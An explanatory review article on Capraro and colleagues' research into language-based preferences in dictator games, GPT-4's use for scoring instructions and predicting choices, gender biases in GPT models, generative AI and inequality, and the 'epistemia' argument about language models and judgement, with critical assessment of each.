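Capraro, Halpern and Perc made these experiments part of a broader, four-step argument in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024.

1. In one-shot anonymous games, many people give as dictators, reject low offers and cooperate. Outcome-based preferences can explain all of this.
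2. Other findings do not fit any preference over outcomes. In an experiment by the economist John List, about 70 per cent of dictators gave something. When List also let them take $1 from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Some people pay $1 to avoid having to play the dictator at all. Others tell the truth when a lie would pay everyone more, and wording changes behaviour in at least four different games.
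3. A different decision rule does not help. Someone who minimises regret, or who looks only at the worst case, still works from the payoffs and should choose the same way whenever the payoffs are the same. Confusion is not enough either. More than 3,500 dictators who had correctly said which choice paid them most still gave away 30.8 per cent on average.
4. Moral preferences can account for these findings, at least qualitatively. But descriptions also matter where morality does not come in. Even experienced doctors judge a treatment differently when they read its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. Utility should therefore depend on how people describe what happens, with moral preferences as a special case.

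The second step supports the conclusion less than it might seem to. List changed the options people had, as did the experiments that let people avoid the game. Truth-telling concerns the kind of act a person performs. All of these are evidence against outcome-based preferences, but only the wording experiments bear directly on language-based preferences, which depend on the words that describe the available actions.

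Halpern had already worked on a formal version with Adam Bjorndahl and Rafael Pass. It starts with a language, which is a set of sentences about the game. A situation is a complete and consistent description in that language, and each player assigns a utility to every situation. The language can be much coarser than the world. The review relies mainly on this coarseness in its treatment of the Allais paradox, a famous problem in the theory of risky choice.

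Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. But a person can have both if they think only in phrases such as "likely", "unlikely" and "slight chance", and treat these as probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.025. If they value $1 million at 1, $5 million at 3 and nothing at −10, the first gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.95 to them, which is less than the 1 from the certain million. With the exact probabilities, it would be worth 1.09. In the second pair, 10 and 11 per cent are both "unlikely", so the person chooses the larger prize.

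The example shows that a coarse vocabulary can produce the paradox, but it is not evidence that people use this vocabulary, because the theorists chose the phrases, the cut-off points and the utilities. Capraro and his co-authors say they know of no econometric study measuring how much behaviour language-based models explain. They suggest measuring this with sentiment analysis, which automatically scores how positive or negative a text is.

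### Whether words change preferences or only beliefs and norms

An economist can accept every experiment in the review and still doubt that preferences depend on words. People cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game", but perhaps the name only changes what they expect the other player to do. If Anna likes to cooperate with people who cooperate, and the word "community" makes her expect Bruno to cooperate, she may cooperate without any change in her preferences. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues explained a similar effect by assuming that the name changes beliefs about the other player's altruism.

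This explanation mostly does not apply to the dictator game. The recipient does nothing, so the dictator has no action to predict, yet the verb still affects the dictator's choice. Beliefs could still play an indirect role, because a dictator may care what the recipient or the experimenter thinks of them. Economists have modelled such concerns as "psychological games" since 1989.

Norms are a more serious problem for the argument. A participant who reads "steal" learns that the money counts as someone else's and that most people would disapprove of taking it. In 2013 Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber had already proposed a utility function that adds an action's social appropriateness to its monetary value. A new word changes the appropriateness, so the function needs no further term for language. Capraro and Vanzo used a variant of this function to explain their own results. In *From Outcome-Based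 to Language-Based Preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc concede that general models of framing can fit all of their evidence if one picks suitable frames and utilities. They reply that those models leave out language itself, so certain questions never come up, such as why drivers care when the price of petrol rises from $3.99 to $4.00 but not when it rises from $3.98 to $3.99.

That is a fair reason to study language, but it does not establish a new kind of preference. Establishing one would require showing that words change choices even when beliefs and norms are held fixed. In the 2019 experiment, the moral ratings changed along with the choices, as the norm explanation predicts. Milder rewording also has less reliable effects. Some experiments found that dictators were more generous when they took from the recipient's money instead of giving from their own, but at least four others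 did not.

### Scoring instructions with GPT-4

SentiWordNet could not measure what the words convey in a game's instructions because it scores a word in isolation, or at most in one of its dictionary senses. A language model can read the whole set of instructions. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to score three actions in each dictator game: keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. They pasted in the instructions and asked GPT-4 to estimate how negative or positive 1,000 people in the country of the experiment would rate each action, on average, from 1 to 7. They deleted the chat after each set of instructions so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

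They assumed that utility depends on money and on sentiment, but they did not write down a function that combines the two. Instead, they derived a prediction that should hold for many such functions. If giving half has at least as good a score as giving everything, no one has a reason to give everything, because giving half also leaves more money. The relevant quantity is then the score for half minus the score for keeping. If giving everything scores higher, both generous actions are in play, and they used the average of the two:

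ΔS = S_half − S_zero if S_all ≤ S_half, and ΔS = (S_all + S_half)/2 − S_zero otherwise.

People are expected to be more generous when ΔS is larger. In one experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues, GPT-4 scored keeping, giving half and giving everything at 2.15, 5.40 and 6.20 when the instructions described the choice as giving. The last two scores average 5.80, so ΔS = 5.80 − 2.15 = 3.65. When the instructions described the choice as taking, the scores were 1.50, 2.50 and 6.00, and ΔS was 2.75. Average giving was also lower in the second case, at 22.7 per cent compared with 26.1 per cent. In a parallel pair of conditions with less informed recipients, ΔS was slightly higher for taking (about 3.63) than for giving (3.50), but average giving was lower, at 18.9 per cent compared with 21.3 per cent.

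For the six verbs, where giving half was impossible, subtracting the score for keeping from the score for giving everything yields 2.5 for *boost* and *donate*, 3.0 for *give*, 3.5 for *demand* and *take*, and 5.0 for *steal*. This order is close to that of the actual choices, and much closer than the order from SentiWordNet.

The full analysis covered 61 conditions from 12 articles. Because experiments differ in their participants' nationality and age, among other things, Capraro and colleagues ran a separate regression within each article and then pooled the slopes. The pooled slope was 0.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13), so each additional point of ΔS was associated with roughly eight percentage points more generosity. They left out one article because ΔS was the same in all four of its conditions. The slope stayed at 0.08 or 0.09 when they changed the prompt, although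 the lower bound of the confidence interval was 0.00 in one version.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4's scores carry information about behaviour, but weaker evidence about wording, because the conditions often differed in more than words. One article compared real with hypothetical money, and another varied whether a die roll, a quiz or seniority decided who became the dictator. People may reasonably think that a dictator who earned the role has a better claim to the money, and GPT-4's scores may reflect that change in the situation. Only experiments like the one with six verbs, where the situation stays fixed, can isolate the effect of language.

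### The LENS model

*Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2025) presents a model of how wording might affect decisions. LENS stands for linguistic content, emotions, norms and strategy. In the model, the description of a decision triggers emotions and suggests norms, which interact to determine what a person does.

The two extreme verbs of 2019 illustrate how wording can affect a dictator's decision to keep fifty cents. If the instructions call keeping the money "not boosting" the other participant, the raters in the preprint put it at about 0.06 on the moral scale, which is practically neutral. One participant explained that not boosting "wasn't that bad". If the instructions call it "stealing", the rating falls to −0.43, and another participant wrote of feeling like "a terrible person" at the thought of it. Changing the verb changes both the emotion and the norm, and the share who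 keep the money falls from 95 to 70.5 per cent.

Experiments directly support the path from language to norms. Changing the label changed moral judgements in the six-verb study and in the experiments with David Rand on equality and efficiency. Other researchers have found that words also affect what people believe others approve of. Little research has examined whether words change beliefs about what others do.

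The evidence for the path from language to emotions is weaker. The 2019 raters reported somewhat different feelings for different verbs, but the differences were smaller than for moral judgements and did not follow the predicted order. Capraro also cites the GPT-4 scores, but they do not separate the two paths, because someone who calls stealing "very negative" may be expressing a moral judgement as much as an emotion.

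Several experiments show that emotions can change people's choices. People who had recalled an angry experience lied more, and people who had recalled a guilty one lied less. Telling people to rely on emotion increased cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. None of these effects came from the wording of the options, so they don't show that framing works through emotions.

Many studies have examined the path from norms to strategy, linking what people think is right with what they do. In private one-shot games, personal norms generally predict choices better than beliefs about what others approve of, while in public the two seem about equally important. But some attempts to increase honesty by reminding people of norms had no effect, and in one task, where participants could overpay themselves for completed work, a reminder of personal norms made them more self-serving.

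Capraro says that the interaction between emotions and norms remains largely unexplored. He describes the model as qualitative and has yet to give it a utility function. It predicts that people will choose an action less often when its wording makes it feel worse and seem less acceptable, and it would be surprising if that were false. A sharper test would need wording that has opposite effects on emotions and norms, for example by making an act more pleasant but seem less right. The 2019 data cannot provide this test because both kinds of rating fit the choices.

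### Asking chatbots to predict the choices

A separate project asked chatbots to predict behaviour directly, without using sentiment scores. For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, first posted in 2023, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions of 108 dictator games from 38 articles and 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and asked how 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose. The main results concern GPT-4 because Bard and Bing often misunderstood the question or got stuck repeating errors.

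In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6 per cent of the money on average, and GPT-4 predicted 42.4 per cent. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94. For 41 games the researchers could also compare the whole distribution:

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 identified the three most common choices but greatly overestimated people's generosity. Its underestimate of how many people give half may be partly due to the method. When GPT-4 answered with a range, such as 5 to 9 euros out of 16, the researchers spread its estimate evenly over the range, which flattens any peak inside it. The results were similar when they excluded the 11 games that were hardest to convert.

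In the eight games that allowed taking, GPT-4 correctly predicted less giving than in the standard game, but it still predicted that dictators would give 17.6 per cent on average. In fact, they took money from the recipient on average (−16.7 per cent). GPT-4 correctly identified *steal* as the verb, among the six, that produces the most generosity. It predicted that 55 per cent of people would not steal, against 29.5 per cent in the experiment, and that 37 per cent would boost, against 5 per cent. Capraro and colleagues suspect that the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers biased GPT-4 towards a flattering view of human nature, though they could not test this.

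The study's models date from 2023, so the twelve-point error describes GPT-4 as it was then. The method remains useful for newer systems because they can be tested with the same instructions and compared with the same human results.

Most of the experiments were done before GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so their results could have been in that data. Capraro and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the articles available before 2021 and got the same results. They also found that accuracy did not differ significantly between articles published before and after 2021, though GPT-4 should have done better on the older ones if it had been recalling their results. Its prediction for *boost* is also hard to explain by recall, since the 5 per cent figure had been public since 2019.

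But a model can learn the general findings of a literature without memorising its tables. Many papers report that dictators tend to keep everything or give half, and that they give less when they can also take. GPT-4 got these patterns right, but that does not show that it could predict how people would behave in an unfamiliar game. The same concern applies to the sentiment scores, because the order of the six verbs was published before GPT-4 existed. Newer models may also have been trained on the chatbot study itself, including an appendix that lists the average for every game. A convincing test now needs experiments whose results were unpublished when the model's training ended.

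### *The Economics of Language*

*The Economics of Language* (Capraro, 2026), published by Cambridge University Press, brings this work together. According to its abstract, language models can predict behaviour in economic games more accurately than traditional outcome-based models. The book also develops the LENS model, with formal modelling and examples.

How much the claim means depends on the comparison. When only the wording changes, an outcome-based model has to predict the same choices, so any method that distinguishes *steal* from *boost* will do better at ranking the conditions. But for predicting the level of generosity, a flat guess of 14.1 per cent, the overall average, would have been closer to the truth than GPT-4's 2023 prediction for each of the six verbs. Nobody knows that average before running the experiment, but an outcome-based model fitted to earlier dictator games might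 come reasonably close. A fair comparison would give both models the same past data and test them on new games.

In *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable*, a post on his publisher's blog, Capraro (2026) says that economists long avoided language because it seemed too hard to measure, and that this "is no longer true". He adds that language matters in practice because people increasingly ask AI systems what to buy, how to invest or which treatment to consider, and the answers depend on how a person or a system has chosen to describe the options. The games offer some evidence that whoever chooses the wording may do so in their own interest. When Capraro, Vanzo and Antonio Cabrales let recipients choose the instructions that dictators would read, a significant proportion picked wording likely to increase their own earnings.

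## Arguments about generative AI, inequality and human judgement

While Capraro was using GPT-4 to score the instructions of dictator games, he was also organising a much broader project on *generative AI*, systems that produce text, images and other content. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues, 2024) reviews the technology's likely effects on information, work, education and healthcare. Capraro has since published experiments on gender bias in GPT models and a conceptual argument that language models do not judge anything.

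### The review of AI and inequality

The review has 33 authors, from fields that include economics, psychology, education, medicine, law and marketing. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both authors, shared the Nobel prize in economics a few months after the review appeared. According to the statement of contributions, Capraro supervised the project with Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, and Riccardo Viale, an economist at Milan-Bicocca, and administered it alone. Nearly everyone drafted text, so he probably brought specialists together to write about their own fields. An earlier manuscript lists 31 authors, without the marketing scholars Werner Kunz and Stefanie Paluch.

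In each domain the review describes ways in which AI could narrow gaps between people and ways in which it could widen them. These are some of the main ones:

| Domain | Narrowing | Widening |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Translations and simplified summaries open up texts that people could not use before | Cheap, personally targeted falsehoods reach the groups most likely to believe them |
| Work | An assistant gives novices some of the know-how of experienced staff | Employers treat staff as interchangeable, so the gains never reach wages |
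| Education | Adaptive software finds what a pupil has not understood | Pupils without good access fall behind, and automated marking can reproduce bias |
| Healthcare | Mobile apps bring advice to places with few doctors | Poor connections and weak digital skills keep people there from using them |

The evidence is strongest for work. In one study that the review cites, a software company gave its customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled resolved about 34 per cent more. In another, consultants of below-average ability improved by 43 per cent with GPT-4, and those above average by 17 per cent. Personal computers mostly helped educated workers, so Capraro and colleagues think generative AI could reverse some of the inequality that earlier technology produced.

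These studies measured output, but inequality depends on pay and jobs. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had co-written the customer-service study, reported with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Workers that young are often inexperienced, and the assistant had helped inexperienced workers most. Other causes could have contributed to the fall. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records, and neither study shows that pay gaps are closing.

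In education, the design of the software seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it than pupils who practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

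The evidence on misinformation is also mixed. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, Bonnefon and Bago discuss an experiment in which a short, personalised conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average among more than 2,000 believers. The effect lasted at least two months. Later studies found that training chatbots to be persuasive made them less accurate, according to an expert comment published by Spain's Science Media Centre.

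The review's forecasts are hard to assess because most describe how AI "could" help or harm without giving a size or date, so almost any result would fit them.

The policy section argues that the European Union's AI Act, the patchwork of American rules and Britain's plan to rely on existing regulators all pay too little attention to inequality. Its first recommendation is to tax labour and automation equally. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 before tax and 125 after it, while software for the same job costs 110 before tax and 115 after it. The firm will buy the software, although the worker is cheaper before tax. The review also recommends:

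- giving workers a say in how firms introduce AI, and creating "data unions" through which people control their data
- funding research on tools that complement people instead of replacing them
- training teachers, health workers and other professionals to use AI
- developing ways to identify AI-generated content, and teaching the public to check facts
- placing AI experts inside government.

Much of this list draws on a 2023 policy memo by Acemoglu, David Autor and Johnson. The review presents the measures as proposals to study and debate, and does not estimate their costs or effects.

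Capraro and colleagues are more cautious about using AI to write policy. They cite Capraro's finding that GPT-4 overestimates people's generosity, and they argue that a chatbot cannot easily avoid harm, treat all groups fairly and respect every culture at the same time. In the worst case, they write, a small group of similar people would determine the values of the whole system.

### Gender bias in GPT

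Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then on people's ratings of its answers. Fulgu and Capraro (2024) suspected that the second stage had made GPT models overcorrect for sexism. Their paper, *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, reports seven studies.

The first three studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with twenty pairs of sentences written in the style of a schoolchild, including spelling mistakes. In seventeen pairs, one sentence fitted a stereotype of girls and the other a stereotype of boys. The remaining three pairs were controls that stated the writer's gender. The researchers asked each model to imagine the writer of each sentence and give a name, age and gender, repeating this ten times per sentence in a new chat each time. An "inclusivity index" measured how often the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

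| Model | Girl-typed sentences | Boy-typed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

GPT-3.5 always gave a female name to the child who wanted to be a firefighter, GPT-4 did so in most runs, and GPT-4o never did. The prompt asked for an imagined writer, so a girl who plays football is not a mistake. A clearer error came from a control sentence in which the child draws "ourselfs" as a boy. GPT-3.5 made the writer a girl nine times out of ten, and five of those nine responses included diversity as a reason.

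The other four studies put moral questions to GPT-4 alone, and three of them asked it to rate its agreement from 1 to 7. In the first, GPT-4 answered 1 all fifty times when asked whether it is acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The average was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person. In the next study, the averages were 1 for abusing a woman and 4.2 for abusing a man. For torture they were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that could be due to chance. Fulgu and Capraro had predicted this contrast between abuse and torture, because torture is less central to debates about gender equality. When they asked GPT-4 to rank the acts themselves, with no apocalypse to prevent, it put sacrifice or torture first and made no distinction by gender, so they conclude that the bias is implicit.

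The last study used a fuller story. A bomb-disposal expert can disarm a nuclear bomb only by kidnapping an innocent person and using physical violence to cause extreme stress. The expert was either Andrew or Amanda, and the victim either Adam or Anna. GPT-4's average agreement that the violence was acceptable was as follows (the paper gives the highest and lowest values, and the other two follow from its reported differences):

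| | Victim is Adam | Victim is Anna |
|---|---|---|
| **Amanda acts** | 6.40 | 3.10 |
| **Andrew acts** | 3.85 | 1.75 |

The gaps are large, but their cause is less certain. Fulgu and Capraro attribute them to the second stage of training, partly because people in earlier experiments showed no comparable effect of the actor's gender. They did not test this directly by comparing a model before and after that stage. Their last study also fits this explanation poorly. Hurting a captive to cause extreme stress is effectively torture, yet here the victim's gender mattered a great deal, even when a woman did the hurting. GPT-4 may have reacted to particular phrases. "Abuse a woman" may suggest sexual violence, while torture to stop a bomb is a stock example in ethics classes.

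Repeating a question twenty or fifty times tests how consistently GPT-4 answers that wording. The results might change with a different wording, so the very small p-values overstate how general the findings are. The stereotype results were weaker in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, but the paper has no such comparison for the moral dilemmas. The dilemma results describe GPT-4 as it was in 2024, and current models may answer differently.

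### Text as a random walk

The gender results reappear as an example in a more ambitious paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which contains no new experiment. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that a language model can produce the same answer as a person without exercising judgement. Walter Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who has long studied the spread of misinformation.

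The paper begins by explaining how a model generates text, which it divides into *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The paper describes this as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose connections carry probabilities. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra 70 per cent, Sydney 25 and Melbourne 5. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to favour likely tokens. Halving it from 1 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so Canberra rises to 88 per cent and Sydney falls to 11. If training had given Sydney the 70 per cent and Canberra the 25, the same setting would have raised Sydney to 88. Sampling uses likelihood and has no separate test for truth. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors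 infer that such a system should be expected to produce false statements, or "hallucinations", and that it produces true ones when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something external constrains the output.

They then divide human judgement into seven stages and set a stage of the model's processing beside each. The resulting differences are their "fault lines":

| Fault line | People | Language models, according to the paper |
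|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from perception and social contact | start from text |
| Parsing | recognise situations | cut strings into tokens |
| Experience | use memories, concepts and intuitive physics | use statistical associations |
| Motivation | have emotions and goals | have none |
| Causality | reason about causes | rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | must always produce an answer |
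| Value | have something at stake | predict the next token |

The paper's example for grounding is a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". Someone in the room would hear a threat, but a model that has only the words may read them as neutral. The example for parsing is that a tokeniser might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". The gender studies illustrate motivation, since training on ratings can produce odd patterns without giving a model any values. According to the paper, GPT accepts torturing a woman to prevent the apocalypse, but this overstates the result, which was an average of 4.25 on a seven-point scale.

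The paper calls the result of relying on such systems *epistemia*, which it defines as "the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Readers have to compare the several documents a search engine returns, but they can get a chatbot's single finished answer without weighing any evidence. Quattrociocchi had already used the term with other co-authors earlier in 2025. In the paper with Capraro and Perc, the condition persists even when every answer is correct.

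### Whether the premises hold

The paper appears to have no published rebuttal, but its premises are part of an older dispute. It relies on Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded to that line of thought in 2022, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

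The random walk correctly describes the output, but it leaves out how the model calculates the probabilities. They depend on the whole text so far, so each point of the graph has to be a text, not a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. No model could store a probability for every connection between them, so it has to compute each one, and the computation could in principle involve a model of the world. A chess program that draws its moves at random from a list of probabilities is also on a random walk, even if it worked out the probabilities by looking twenty moves ahead.

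Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, has found such internal models in some cases. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network never saw a board, but the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar with a Claude model in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers substituted California for Texas in that representation, it answered Sacramento. These selected examples contradict the general claim that a system trained to predict tokens can learn only surface associations,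 though they do not show that a model has beliefs in the human sense.

The Anthropic study is also relevant to metacognition. It found internal features that lead Claude to decline to answer by default, and others that switch this off when a name is familiar. Some hallucinations occurred when a name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person. This mechanism is a crude and fallible check, but the paper says that models have none. The paper cites a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala to support its view that hallucination is built in. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, and ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that recur or follow rules, such as arithmetic.

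The other disputed premise is that more data and more parameters refine the probabilities but do not "alter the underlying computation". Even if the training rule stays the same, a network can learn to compute in different ways. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a small network that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised the examples. With more training it came to represent numbers as rotations around a circle, and it could then add pairs it had never seen. The change came from longer training, not greater size, so it does not prove that scale has the same effect. Developers have also changed the rule itself. By early 2025 some were rewarding models for correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, which gives true answers an advantage that the paper's account of training leaves out.

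The proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the paper. In August, OpenAI's system constructed a non-sofic group that was not in any text it had learned from, although the argument drew on earlier human work. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors can point out that a proof checker is one of the external constraints they allow for. While that explains why people can trust the proof, it does not explain how the system produced it, because a checker only accepts or rejects, and text that merely sounds like a proof almost never passes.

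The comparison also makes human judgement look better than it is. In Capraro's own experiments, changing "boost" to "steal" made generosity about six times as common, a large effect for a change in wording. The paper grants that human judgement is slow and biased, but argues that feedback from the world and other people counters its errors. A model also gets feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

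A more modest version of Epistemia survives these objections. People do use fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, as the paper documents from research on witnesses and juries, and a finished answer makes it easy to skip checking. The comment from the Science Media Centre, evidently by Quattrociocchi, treats the studies of persuasive chatbots as a sign of the same shift. Those studies show that persuasiveness and accuracy can diverge when developers train for persuasion. But the paper makes a stronger claim, that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. People also accept finished answers from doctors and encyclopedias. If that is acceptable because someone has already weighed the evidence, the argument depends on whether an AI system can do any of that weighing, which is the point in dispute.

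### Proposals on evaluation, governance and education

Quattrociocchi and colleagues want tests that do more than compare a model's answers with human ones. These would check whether a model expresses uncertainty at the right times, asks for missing information, declines when it should, and changes its conclusions when causes change but familiar correlations do not. Such tests are useful, but they still measure behaviour. If a model passed them all, the authors would have to decide whether it had the capacities they say its architecture rules out.

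On governance, they would distinguish AI that assists a decision from AI that effectively makes one, and require a named person to be accountable where the stakes are high. They consider a "made with AI" label insufficient and want users to know whether a system checked its sources and whether a claim is supported or conjectural. They regard document retrieval and other tools as partial remedies that can also make a weak answer more convincing.

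They also want regulators to treat the erosion of standards of evidence as a category of risk separate from toxic content and malicious use. Capraro has taken no documented position on catastrophic risk. The 2024 review mentions the "downfall of humanity" only as something pessimists forecast, and it closes by quoting Stephen Hawking, who expected powerful AI to turn out either better or worse for people than anything else in their history. Neither paper estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

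The proposal for education is "epistemic literacy". Students would learn to distinguish a system that retrieves evidence from one that composes text, and to check answers more carefully when more depends on them. Schools and employers would have to say who is responsible for work done with AI. This advice makes sense whether or not language models contain models of the world. Bini and Quattrociocchi (2026), in *Epistemia in the classroom*, go further, arguing that a well-written text is no longer good evidence that a student has understood something. They want schools to look instead at how well students can question a text.
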